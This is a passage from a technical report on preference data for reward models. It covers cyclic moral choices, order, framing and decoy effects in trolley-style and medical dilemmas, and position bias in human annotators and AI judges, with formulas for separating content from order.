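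Ines could refuse to work through the pairs and just pick someone. Baumann recommends this when no option is best, and it may be tolerable for three patients with similar claims. It is much less tolerable for the long chains, where picking at random would be absurd. Handfield (2014), in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, observes that if every option is worse than some other, a person looking at the whole set has no more reason to avoid the torture than the mosquito bite at the other end of the chain.

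### Large numbers and doubtful steps

The chains also involve durations that nobody can imagine well. A person's sense of how bad a hangnail is probably doesn't grow much between one million years and 34 million, however much worse the longer one really is. Handfield doubts that anyone can reliably compare such durations with torture. But he also builds a chain of twelve experiences with much shorter durations, from a month of torture to a mosquito bite, and the puzzle remains. The objection doesn't apply to Ines or Fred, whose cycles involve three options and ordinary quantities.

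Another objection, from Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve, is that the chain could go on forever without reaching mild discomfort if each step reduced the pain by less than the one before. *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* discusses this objection. Temkin's version avoids it by specifying a finite number of steps.

Handfield thinks the weakest point is the claim that every step makes things worse. He suggests that some neighbouring options are neither better than, worse than, nor equal to each other, because intensity and duration can't always be compared precisely. Hájek and Rabinowicz propose something similar for chains of populations, where some steps are only "almost better", a relation that can form cycles even though "better" can't.

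Either suggestion would explain some circular choices by people whose values are not circular. If people who must pick one patient decide such cases by a secondary consideration, such as waiting time, their recorded choices could form a cycle that they would never assert as a moral view.

### Could noisy judgments reveal a moral cycle?

In *Intransitivity Is Invisible*, Hanson argues that even if the moral truth contained cycles, people could never learn this from their intuitions. He compares the problem to spotting alien spaceships. If one in a million people who look at clouds wrongly think they see a spaceship, their reports can't reveal that one in a billion really do. Because moral intuitions vary with the person, the occasion and the wording, he claims that errors alone would produce about as many cycles as researchers observe. Since most intuitions are transitive, he concludes that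 error best explains the exceptions.

Hanson cites no study for the claim about error rates, and it is doubtful as a general claim about people's choices. Researchers can separate cycles from random error by repeating questions, because a cycle that someone gives repeatedly can be detected even if people's answers are generally noisy. For errors to explain the cycles in May's experiment, they would have had to favour one direction to an extraordinary degree.

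His argument is stronger as a claim about moral truth. Repetition removes random errors but not systematic ones. Someone who ignores features on which the options look similar will do so every time, and the resulting cycle will look as stable as one that reflects moral insight. To tell the two apart, researchers have to find out which rule the person used and whether there is a good reason to follow it.

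### When to smooth a cycle away

Fitting one score per option averages out a cycle, which is rarely the best correction even if the person has made a mistake. In Ines's case, moving from B to A trades two years of waiting for five years of life, and so does moving from C to B, so moving from C to A trades four years for ten, at the same rate. If she weighed the two features in fixed proportion, she would rank the patients A, B, C or C, B, A, unless all three tied. Bradley-Terry gives them equal scores, which matches neither ranking.

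Two of her three choices fit the ranking C, B, A. But if she made those two only because five years looked too small to matter, the third is the better guide, and the correct ranking is A, B, C. A developer can't tell from the choices alone whether this is what happened. Voorhoeve and colleagues recommend avoiding comparisons that are likely to make people neglect a feature. For cycles already in the data, it would help to ask again with the differences stated directly, such as "five more years of life".

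If a cycle comes from counting advantages, the developer should instead ask raters how large each advantage is. If it comes from a group's votes, there may be no error to correct, and the developer has to decide whose views should prevail.

It often helps to ask the person who made the choices. Bar-Hillel and Margalit write that most people want their choices to be transitive, and that people are more willing to weigh one feature against another once they realise their choices form a cycle. If Ines sees her three choices together and withdraws one, the developer can use the other two. If she says she can't compare the patients, equal scores are a reasonable approximation. If she stands by all three choices, equal scores misrepresent her, because she isn't indifferent between any two of the patients.

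## Do the cases shown before or alongside a dilemma change the verdict?

Experiments on moral dilemmas show that both an earlier case and the alternative shown beside an option can change people's verdicts, and sometimes reverse them. Annotators who compare options for a reward model have usually just judged another case, and they see each option next to an alternative. Developers nonetheless fit the model as though neither affected the annotator's judgment.

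### The same dilemma, first or second

Most research on the effect of earlier cases uses the trolley problem. In one version, Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In another, Push, the only way to save the five is to push a hiker with a heavy backpack in front of the boxcar. People who judge only Switch tend to accept diverting the boxcar, while people who judge only Push tend to reject pushing the hiker.

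In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) looked for sequence effects, in which judging one case changes how people judge a later one. They gave pairs of dilemmas in different orders to philosophers, other academics and non-academics. Schwitzgebel (2011) reports the share of each group who rated diverting and pushing as equally good or bad in a summary, *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios*.

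| | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics | 50% | 75% |

The philosophers did no better than laypeople on this test, which bears on the expertise defence. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes this defence as the argument, made by some philosophers, that unreliable intuitions among laypeople are little evidence about the intuitions of trained experts.

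In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman ran a larger test with 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Each participant rated Switch and either Push or Drop (in which a lever opens a trapdoor under the victim). The scale ran from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral.

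| Case | Average rating when first | Average rating when second |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |

Ratings of Switch moved the most, by 0.62 standard deviations, from mildly good to slightly bad. The share of people who rated Push and Switch equally rose from 24% when Switch came first to 45% when Push came first.

Philosophers' average ratings depended on order as much as other people's did, and the sample was large enough that even a small difference would probably have been detected. Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and imagine different versions of each case, and they had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, but the order of the cases affected them just as much. Of the philosophers, 77% already knew the trolley problem and 40% said they had held a stable opinion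 about it, and neither group was less affected. Developers therefore can't assume that expert or slower annotators will be free of order effects.

These are ratings of single acts, while reward models mostly learn from choices. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tested choices, using a disease that will kill 800 people unless someone intervenes. Program A saves 200 people for certain, and program B has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Other participants read about the same programs in terms of how many people would die. On their first choice, 79% of philosophers picked the risky program when the description mentioned deaths, compared with 32% when it mentioned lives saved.

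Each participant then made a similar choice with the opposite wording, about a nuclear accident if the disease had come first and about the disease otherwise. Their second choices shifted toward those that people usually make under the first wording. The reported odds ratios imply a shift of about 20 percentage points in each direction. A choice can therefore depend on the wording of the previous one, even when the two cases concern different disasters.

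### Which verdicts move

Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, noticed that people in earlier experiments judged an acceptable act more harshly after an unacceptable one, but didn't judge an unacceptable act more leniently after an acceptable one. In one experiment, 94% of participants accepted diverting the trolley when that case came first, and 78% did when it followed Push. Acceptance of pushing was about the same in either position, at 48% and 46%. The effect can also carry over from one kind of story to another. In another experiment, support for diverting the trolley fell from 2.9 to 1.5, on a scale from −5 to +5, after people had judged two cases about killing a healthy person to save five patients.

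Wiegmann and colleagues then tested the pattern on 50 students. Each student judged five cases in which saving three railway workers would kill one person, rating the action from 1 (should not do it at all) to 6 (absolutely should). The cases ran from Push to Standard, which is much like Switch, and the three in between introduced the differences gradually. Half of the students started with Push and half with Standard. A separate group of 20 people had judged each case on its own.

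| Case | Judged alone | Series starting with Standard | Series starting with Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 1.95 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| Trap | 3.40 | 3.24 | 2.12 |
| Redirect | 4.15 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Run Over | 4.40 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Standard | 4.45 | 4.08 | 2.68 |

Starting with Push reversed the majority verdict on Standard. In that order, 68% of students opposed diverting the train, compared with 32% when Standard came first. Students who rejected the first case usually rejected the last one too, but many who accepted the first case rejected the last. Of the 20 students who began by rejecting Push, 17 rejected diverting the train at the end. Of the 17 who began by accepting the diversion, 11 rejected Push at the end.

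The researchers think the effect was so strong because each case closely resembled the one before, but they didn't compare gradual with sudden changes. The groups were also small. Of the people who judged Standard alone, 85% agreed with the diversion, compared with only 68% of those who judged it first in the series, even though neither group had seen an earlier case. The claim that earlier cases don't affect judgments of unacceptable acts also looks too strong, since both Push and Drop became slightly more acceptable after Switch in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's larger sample.

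### Why a refusal carries over

One explanation is that people carry a principle from one case to the next. Wiegmann and colleagues suggest that people feel more need to justify forbidding an act than allowing it. Someone who rejects Push may think, "You must not kill an innocent person", and this principle also rules out the other four acts. Someone who accepts diverting the train may not look for a principle, and so has none to apply to Push.

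The evidence that the order of cases affects people's stated principles is weak. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked philosophers about the doctrine of the double effect, the principle that using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect. In 2012, 62% of those who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. In 2015, the figures were 59% and 62%, so the effect had disappeared.

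Another explanation is pressure to be consistent. *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* (Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues, 2017) cites several studies in which people tried to give similar cases the same answer. A participant who has just condemned one killing may feel uncomfortable approving another with the same death toll. But this pressure alone should raise approval of Push after Switch as much as it lowers approval of Switch after Push. Emotion might account for the difference. If people find pushing someone to their death so repellent that they won't reconsider it, they can be consistent only by changing their view of Switch.

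A third explanation, which Wiegmann later developed with the psychologist Michael Waldmann, concerns which causes and effects people notice. In Push, the act saves the five by way of the victim, so people can't think about the rescue without thinking about what happens to him. In Switch, diverting the boxcar saves the five and separately kills the one, so people can concentrate on the rescue. People who read Push first notice the path from the act to the victim, then look for the same path in Switch and find it. People who read Switch first notice a rescue that doesn't depend on the victim, but Push contains no such rescue.

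These explanations can all be true at once, and Wiegmann and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate them. When an annotator works through a varied list of tasks, a principle or a causal structure should influence only the later cases it fits, whereas a strong emotion might also affect unrelated ones.

### Could the change be reasonable?

The philosophers Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood object that some sequence effects may reflect learning rather than bias. Participants usually judge the first case before they see the second. Someone who has just thought about the hiker may realise that the person on the sidetrack has a similar claim not to be killed, which is a good reason to judge Switch more harshly. To rule this out, researchers would have to collect verdicts only after participants had seen every case. Horne and Livengood also point out that order affects perception,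 and we don't stop trusting perception because of it.

Schwitzgebel replies that how much we should worry depends on how large and common order effects are, and that they seem both large and common in moral dilemmas. He accepts that novices might learn from the first case, but doubts that philosophers who already know the trolley problem would learn much from a short questionnaire. He also notes that participants answered the question about double effect after seeing both cases, so learning partway through can't explain why order affected their answers. This last argument is weaker now because the result didn't recur in 2015. The argument about expertise is stronger, although an expert can still be reminded of something they had overlooked.

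The philosopher Regina Rini asks why the experts didn't remember their earlier opinions. Perhaps those affected had never formed any. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 results count against this, because philosophers who reported a stable opinion were affected as much as the rest. Rini answers that professionals may be reluctant to describe their views as unstable, so these reports might not identify the philosophers whose opinions were stable.

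Sequence effects are a problem for a reward model whether or not they are reasonable. If people learn from Push, their verdict on Switch is better informed when they see Push first. But the training data normally don't record what an annotator judged beforehand, so the fitting procedure gives verdicts on Switch the same weight whether or not the annotator had already seen Push.

### One at a time or side by side

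The options shown alongside a case can matter as much as the cases that came before it. Barak-Corren and colleagues illustrate this with two job offers. One pays you and similar candidates $75,000 each. The other pays you $85,000 and them $95,000. People who consider the offers one at a time tend to rate the equal one higher, but people who see both together tend to prefer the one that pays them more. Psychologists call these two conditions separate and joint evaluation.

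Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2023), in *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas*, found a similar change in moral judgments. They wrote six pairs of dilemmas. In one dilemma of each pair, a person kills someone indirectly, through some intervening mechanism, to save 5 others. In the other, the person kills someone directly and brutally to save 100. The researchers assigned each of 305 people to judge only the direct killings, only the indirect ones, or both versions on the same page. Higher ratings mean that people considered the act more right.

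| | Direct killing, saves 100 | Indirect killing, saves 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate evaluation | 0.13 | 1.32 |
| Joint evaluation | 0.59 | 0.50 |

Landy and colleagues call this a reversal. The difference between the two conditions is statistically significant, but the direct killing leads by only 0.09 points in joint evaluation, and individual ratings had a standard deviation of almost 3. It is safer to conclude from this experiment that a clear preference for the indirect killing disappeared. The published paper, *Moral preference reversals*, covers six studies with 719 people and reports that the ranking also reversed when the same people judged the acts in both conditions.

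The usual explanation is that some features are hard to judge without a comparison. Anyone can tell that a brutal killing is horrifying, but it is harder to judge how much better saving 100 people is than saving 5 when only one of the numbers is shown. In a related result, *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making* reports that when participants evaluated two choices together, their approval depended on the total harm and not on whether someone had caused the harm or merely allowed it.

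However, joint evaluation can also lead people to reject acts that save more lives. Barak-Corren and colleagues compared Drop with a version of Switch with the same numbers of deaths. People who judged the cases separately mostly accepted diverting the train and rejected dropping the victim, as they would if they cared whether the death was intended. People who judged them together tended to abandon that distinction. Some accepted both acts because each saved more lives, and others rejected both because each killed someone, a split that an average would conceal. The researchers warn that joint evaluation may polarise moral judgment.

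The sequence effects fit this result. Barak-Corren and colleagues cite several experiments, including one by Mark Kelman and Tamar Kreps, in which people judged diverting the trolley less permissible after seeing Push. If comparing the cases had made people think about intention, diverting the trolley should have looked better.

When Barak-Corren and colleagues made people choose between two harmful acts, participants preferred the one that saved more lives, even though they found it more repellent. Someone who thinks that killing is always wrong had to pick one anyway, and the number of lives saved is an obvious tiebreaker. Annotators face a similar problem when they think a chatbot should have refused a request but both of its answers help with it.

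### Chances of survival against suffering

Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, tested the same ideas on less violent cases. A total of 500 people rated how ethical it would be to fund programs for treating a fictitious cancer. In each pair of programs, one saved a larger share of patients, and the other relieved a symptom such as chest pain or depression.

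Participants who saw the programs side by side preferred the one that saved more patients, by about half a standard deviation, but those who saw them one after another rated them almost equally. The preference appeared in only one condition and did not reverse, although the paper's title refers to reversals. The researchers excluded about half of the participants for failing a comprehension check, but the results were much the same with everyone included.

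Both this research and the work on killings also used matching, a task in which people fill in a missing number, such as the share of patients a treatment would have to save to be exactly as ethical as another. If they answer 70% and the treatment actually saves 80%, the researchers infer that they prefer that treatment. Lemli and Landy had 138 students complete two sessions at least 13 days apart, matching in one and choosing or rating in the other. The students favoured the treatment that saved more patients in 59% of pairs when matching, but in only 44% when choosing or rating.

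Some of those changes are ordinary inconsistency, since people often answer differently two weeks later. On average across the nine pairs, 29% of answers changed in the predicted direction and 17% in the opposite direction, so the effect of the task is closer to the 12-point difference than to 29%.

Matching had a larger effect on judgments about killing. In one comparison by Landy and colleagues, people favoured the direct killing that saved 100 in 60% of pairs when choosing and 92% when matching. Hamblen, Vazquez and colleagues (2024), in *Forbidden, Permissible, or Required*, also found a reversal between matching and the other tasks when they asked how strongly people believed that each act was forbidden, permissible or required. This may be partly because a blank space for a number directs attention to numbers. The task also assumes that some number of lives would make the acts equal,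 but a person who would reject the direct killing no matter how many lives it saved doesn't believe this.

Choosing and rating gave similar results when people considered both options. When Landy and colleagues tested students twice, the direct killing came out ahead in 54% of pairs among those who chose and 52% among those who rated. Lemli and Landy found no significant difference between the two tasks either. They point out that earlier studies often showed options together for choices and separately for ratings, which mixed the effect of the task with that of the display. The reversals in this work therefore come from separate evaluation and from matching rather than from a general conflict between choosing and rating.

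### A third option that nobody should want

Annotators sometimes compare more than two options. Hao and Lewis (2024), in *Ethical choice reversals*, asked whether adding an inferior option changes people's choice between the other two. In one scenario, participants choose among three rescue plans for a small town hit by a hurricane.

| Plan | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% chance of saving 25 people | 40% chance of saving 25 people |
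| B | 30% chance of saving 33 people | 30% chance of saving 33 people |
| D | 40% chance of saving 22 people | 25% chance of saving 33 people |

Plan D is a decoy, clearly worse than A in the first version and clearly worse than B in the second. In many experiments on consumer goods and gambles, people are more likely to choose whichever option is clearly better than the decoy. Changing the decoy shouldn't affect the choice between A and B, since nobody has a reason to pick it.

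People also switch between A and B by chance, but these switches should be equally likely in either direction. So if the decoy has no effect, about half of all switches should go towards the option that beats it.

Among 51 students, 84% did when the decoy was worse on one feature, and 76% did when it was worse on both. When the decoy was worse than both A and B, the figure was 33%, but there were so few switches that the true figure could be half. A ranking that changes from moment to moment can't explain the effect, because every sensible ranking puts the decoy below the plan that beats it. The decoy therefore never comes first, and the choice between A and B should be the same in both versions.

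Most choices didn't change, and the size of the effect varied. Hao and Lewis tested other scenarios on 475 people. In one, participants chose which prisoner to release from an overcrowded jail, given each prisoner's motive for robbery and chance of reoffending. The decoy influenced choices in some scenarios but not in others. When the decoy was worse on both features, switches in the two directions were equally common overall, at 23% each. In a third experiment, with 456 people and revised scenarios, 9% to 10% of pairs showed the predicted switch and 4% to 5% showed the opposite one. These participants answered both versions in one session and may have remembered their earlier choices.

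Part of the variation may come from disagreement about which option is inferior. The researchers assumed that robbing someone to help a sick child is more forgivable than doing it for a sick parent, but some participants may think the opposite. For them, the intended decoy would be the better of the two.

Hao and Lewis don't consider the effect irrational. If people can only roughly calculate each plan's value, seeing that A is clearly better than another plan gives them some evidence that A is good. In the version with gambles, people who switched towards the favoured option more often also chose gambles with higher expected value. Hao and Lewis didn't find this link in the rescue scenario, perhaps because nearly everyone already chose plans with close to the highest expected value.

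### Different data from the same annotators

These results matter when developers combine different kinds of data. OpenAI, for example, had annotators rank four to nine answers at a time for its 2022 model InstructGPT, and then split each ranking into pairs. The standard extension of Bradley-Terry to lists gives the probability of picking A from three options as

$$P(A \text{ from } A, B, D) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+e^{r_D}}$$

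Dividing this by the corresponding probability for B leaves $e^{r_A-r_B}$. The score of D cancels out, so under the model D does not affect the odds between A and B. The decoy experiments contradict this. Chatbot answers to the same prompt often resemble one another, so a list may well contain a good answer and a slightly worse version of it. If the decoy effect carries over to such lists, the worse version will raise the score of the better one relative to a third answer that takes a different approach.

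Ratings and pairwise choices can also disagree. If a developer asked people to rate the killings one at a time, the indirect killing would score higher by more than a point on the rating scale. If the developer asked them to choose between the two, 60% would choose the direct killing, which gives it a lead of 0.4 under Bradley-Terry. If the developer pooled the two kinds of data, the final ranking would depend on how much of each had been collected.

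Neither format is always right. Someone allocating a kidney has to choose between patients, so side-by-side judgments match that decision. A chatbot user usually reads only one answer, so separate ratings may better predict what the user will find acceptable. But separate ratings may underweight important differences that people notice only when they see the alternatives.

Sequence effects can distort the data even if every annotator uses the same format. Suppose we treat the students' ratings of Standard as choices between diverting the train and doing nothing. Among those who began with Standard, 68% would divert it, which gives diverting a lead of 0.75 in Bradley-Terry scores. Among those who began with Push, 32% would, which gives doing nothing the same lead. If every annotator judges the cases in the same order, hiring more of them only makes the developer more confident in whichever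 answer that order produces. If half see each order, the average is 50% and the model scores the acts as equal, although most people in each group had a clear view. The experiments measured these effects within minutes and over only a few cases, so we don't know whether they persist over a working day of hundreds of varied items.

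## Does it matter which option is shown first in a pair?

If Lena picks whichever of two similar patients is on the left, her answer changes when the patients swap sides. The Bradley-Terry model has no term for position, but adding one shows how much this bias can distort the results.

### Adding a position term

Let d be the advantage of coming first, in the same units as the scores. If A comes first, the log-odds of choosing A are

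$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = r_A - r_B + d$$

If B comes first, B gets the advantage $d$, so the log-odds of choosing A are $r_A - r_B - d$. A negative $d$ means people favour the option shown second.

Suppose A leads B by one point and d, the bias toward the option shown first, is 0.5. Without the bias, people would choose A 73% of the time. With it, they choose A 82% of the time when A comes first and 62% when A comes second. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model would learn a gap of 1.5 instead of 1 if A always came first, and 0.5 if A always came second. If the true gap were only 0.3, always showing A second would make B look better.

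A developer could make this mistake by always showing the new chatbot's answer after the old one's. The bias would then skew the scores, making the new chatbot seem better or worse than it is.

Showing each pair in a fixed order can also create cycles. Suppose three patients, A, B and C, are equally deserving, and annotators always see A before B, B before C, and C before A. If d is 0.5, each patient wins 62% of the time when shown first, so the majority choices form a cycle even though nobody has a circular preference. If d is above 0.69, each wins more than two-thirds of the time, and the choices also violate the triangle inequality.

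Randomising the sides prevents these errors. In the first example, people choose A 82% of the time in half of the comparisons and 62% in the other half. The average is 72.0%, which corresponds to a gap of 0.94 in the model's scores. The better option still scores higher, and its lead is only slightly below the correct value of 1. With the training penalty λ at 0.5, a lead of 1 would multiply an answer's odds by 7.4, while a lead of 0.94 multiplies them by 6.6.

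The gap shrinks more if the bias is stronger. With d at 2, a true gap of 1 would look like 0.45. The size of the effect also depends on whether everyone has a slight bias or a few people ignore the options altogether. The table gives the gap the model learns in three situations.

| True gap | A always first, d = 0.5 | Random sides, d = 0.5 for everyone | Random sides, 5% of people always click left |
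|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 3.50 | 2.89 | 2.59 |
| 5 | 5.50 | 4.88 | 3.43 |

A slight bias hardly affects easy comparisons, because a half-point advantage can't overcome a five-point lead. But people who always click left get half of them wrong, which makes large differences look much smaller.

### Separating content from order

To measure the bias, researchers can show each pair in both orders. Let s(A, B) be the log-odds of choosing the first option when A comes first, and s(B, A) the same when B comes first. The position term has the same sign in both, while the difference between the options changes sign:

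$$\text{content part} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[s(A,B) - s(B,A)] = r_A - r_B$$

$$\text{order part} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[s(A,B) + s(B,A)] = d$$

In the example, people choose A 82% of the time when A comes first, so s(A, B) is 1.5. When B comes first, they choose B 38% of the time, so s(B, A) is −0.5. The true gap is half the difference between these two scores, or 1, and the bias is half their sum, or 0.5.

This calculation needs a percentage or a numerical score for each order. Often researchers have only one choice per order, so they count how often the judge picks the same position both times. That count can be high even without position bias. A judge with no position bias who prefers A by one point picks A 73% of the time in either order. They will pick the first option both times with probability 0.73 × 0.27, or about 20%, and the second option both times just as often. Random variation in their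 choices can therefore look like position bias in 39% of such pairs.

A better measure compares the two kinds of repetition. If the two choices are independent,

$$\frac{P(\text{first option twice})}{P(\text{second option twice})} = e^{(r_A-r_B)+d}\cdot e^{-(r_A-r_B)+d} = e^{2d}$$

Researchers can measure order bias by showing people each pair in both orders, then dividing the number of times they pick the first option shown both times by the number of times they pick the second both times. The difference in appeal between the options cancels out of this ratio, so researchers can pool close and easy pairs. A ratio near one means there is little bias overall, even if people often change their answer when the order is swapped. If being shown first adds d = 0.5 to the log-odds that an option is chosen, people would pick the first option both times about 2.7 times as often as the second.

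### Position bias in people

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five people compare each of several thousand pairs of chatbot answers. In the combined judgments, the second answer won 41.6% of pairs and the first won 36.5%, with the rest too close to call. The second answer's lead was clearest among slight preferences, where it won 18.5% of all pairs and the first won 14.8%.

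The second answer won 53.3% of the tasks that had a winner. For evenly matched answers, this corresponds to a small d of about −0.13. Wang and colleagues point out that stronger chatbots may have written more of the second answers, so this may not be position bias at all. Annotators also rated each answer's helpfulness, and they rated the second answer higher in 39.3% of tasks and the first higher in 33.9%. That is consistent with a real difference in quality, but annotators could see both answers when rating them, so order could have influenced the ratings too.

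Showing the same pair in both orders tests whether order affects the choice. Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, did this with 75 annotators and 750 pairs of chatbot answers. They counted how often people chose whichever answer came first in both orders, and how often they chose whichever came second in both, and reported the larger share, 20%. They conclude that people have some order bias, though less than Vicuna, an early open chatbot that scored 32%.

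The 20% figure for humans doesn't show a bias toward one position. Random choices would give a higher figure, about 25% for each position, and the model predicts 20% for unbiased people who prefer one answer by a single point. To show a bias, the researchers would have to report the shares for both positions and find that one was clearly larger.

The clearest order effects in humans come from people who hardly look at the options. *Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) added a position term for each annotator to a model that predicts choices from score differences. In one task, 94 volunteers judged which of two people looked older. One clicked left 191 times and right 9 times, another clicked left 63 times and never right, and a third clicked right three times as often as left.

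In a task on image quality, several annotators clicked only the left side, one of them 96 times. Xu and colleagues found that the left button was selected by default on the website, so a careless annotator could keep submitting answers without choosing anything. A strong left bias can therefore come from the form rather than from how people perceive the options.

Such annotators are more common in some tasks than in others. *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016) flags at least 20 in the image data, but only 6 of 346 in a task on which of two texts is harder to read. Two of those six had made only five or six choices, all on the left. An unbiased person has a 1 in 16 chance of making all five choices on the same side, so these two may have been flagged by chance.

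### Position bias in AI judges

AI systems now make many of the comparisons that people used to make. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on comparisons by Google's PaLM 2 language models. When judging pairs of summaries in both orders, the largest version chose the same position both times for 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so for 56%. In those pairs, the largest model chose the first summary 94% of the time and the smallest chose the second 99% of the time, which is too lopsided for wavering to explain. The researchers averaged the results from both orders before training on them.

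More recent judges still have the bias. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, had three models compare 27,734 pairs of chatbot answers, with the sides assigned at random. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) audits 21 judges and reports how far each judge's choices depart from an even split between first and second, but not which position it favors. The table compares some of these results with the human figure from HelpSteer2-Preference.

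| Judge | Departure from an even split | Favoured position | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.3 points | Second | Wang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.1 points | Second | Wedgwood and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.2 points | Second | Wedgwood and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.1 points | Second | Wedgwood and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 points | Not reported | *Reliability without Validity* |
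| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 points | Not reported | *Reliability without Validity* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5 points | Not reported | *Reliability without Validity* |
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 points | Not reported | *Reliability without Validity* |

The best AI judges seem no more biased by order than people, and some are much more biased. The comparison is rough because the judges saw different answers than the people did, and the human figure may reflect answer quality. Wedgwood and colleagues report that people in their data chose the second answer almost exactly half the time, but this doesn't measure human bias because the researchers decided which answer counted as second after people had chosen.

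Larger models and models that reason before answering are usually less affected by order, but not always. In the audit, three reasoning models were predicted to stay within five points of an even split, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

A judge can choose the first and second options equally often overall and still change its verdict when their order is swapped. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tests eight AI judges on chatbot answers that contain advertising. Swapping the answers produced inconsistent verdicts 31.4% of the time on average, and 24.4% of the time for the most consistent judge. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges had to pick one of two options for 1,200 pairs in each order. The share of pairs in which they chose the same position both times ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1, compared with the 50% expected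 from random choice.

Some of this inconsistency is probably noise rather than position bias. To separate the two, *BayesJudge* (2026) uses swapped pairs of summaries to estimate a position term for each AI judge, which is −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second summary in both orders for 794 pairs and the first in both orders for only one, so its inconsistency is nearly all bias. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the second in both orders for 68 pairs and the first for 38, which is much closer to the even split that noise alone would produce. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a position term as large as 2.35 would shrink a true score gap of 1 to an estimated 0.35, even if the order were randomized.

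Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, found similar shrinkage in data from older AI judges that chose between human-written and AI-written descriptions. Position decided the outcome for a median of 40% of items. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions over human ones 63% of the time overall, but 83% of the time among items where it gave the same verdict in both orders. The 83% figure probably overstates its preference, because keeping only consistent verdicts removes many close comparisons. GPT-3.5 chose the film summary shown first 11% of the time in one run and 49% in another on the same day, so a developer can't measure a judge's position bias once and assume it will stay the same.

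Position matters most when the two options are close, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of the field. A constant position term, d, predicts this. If d is 0.5, coming first raises an option's chance of being chosen from 50% to 62% when the two are evenly matched, but only from 99.3% to 99.6% when it already leads by five points.

The way a judge receives the options may also matter. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) compared AI coding assistants by giving a judge each assistant's work along with separate reviews of it. They split the scores into a part due to content and a part due to order. When they compared Claude Opus 4.7 with the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, the content part ranged from 0.37 to 0.51 in size across five criteria, and the order part was never above 0.03. When they compared two runs of the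 same assistant, the order part reached 0.04 on one criterion, where the content part was 0.02. These are averages over many tasks, so a bias towards the first assistant on some tasks could cancel a bias towards the second on others.

### An evaluator that learned to prefer the first reply

Position bias can also make a model look far more accurate than it is. In the first version of a 2026 paper, Jan Kirin reported that a small neural network picked the reply people preferred 95.2% of the time. The network read the internal states of a language model as it processed two chatbot replies from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human choices released by Anthropic.

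Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, later withdrew that figure. He had trained the network with the replies in random order but tested it with the preferred reply always first. When he repeated the test on 8,552 pairs, accuracy was 94.9% with the preferred reply first and 19.2% with it second. The network favoured whichever reply came first in 75.8% of pairs. It was right 64.7% of the time when he used only the content part of its scores.

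Kirin checked for order effects in the first version by swapping the replies in 100 pairs. The scores before and after the swap had a correlation of −0.94, which shows that the network responded to the content. But a correlation can't detect a constant bonus for the first reply, because adding the same number to every score leaves it unchanged.

The bonus also gave a false picture of how training had gone.

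| Passes through the training data | Accuracy with the preferred reply first | Accuracy using the content part | Average order part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.0% | 63.7% | +0.53 |
| 2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | +1.26 |
| 3 | 88.6% | 65.0% | +0.83 |
| 4 | 67.0% | 65.3% | −0.04 |
| 5 | 63.0% | 65.3% | −0.12 |

The network's ability to recognise the preferred reply rose slightly and then levelled off, while its bias towards the first reply grew and then disappeared. This change in bias is why the first column of accuracies peaks after two passes and then falls sharply.

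Randomising the order during the test would have shown that the accuracy was inflated, but it would not have removed the bias from each verdict. After two passes, accuracy in random order would have been 57.1%, well below the 64.7% that Kirin got by scoring each pair in both orders and combining the scores.

A standard reward model scores each reply separately, so it can't directly learn to prefer the one shown first. It can still learn this bias indirectly, from annotators or AI judges who saw the replies in a fixed order.

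### Left and right in moral dilemmas

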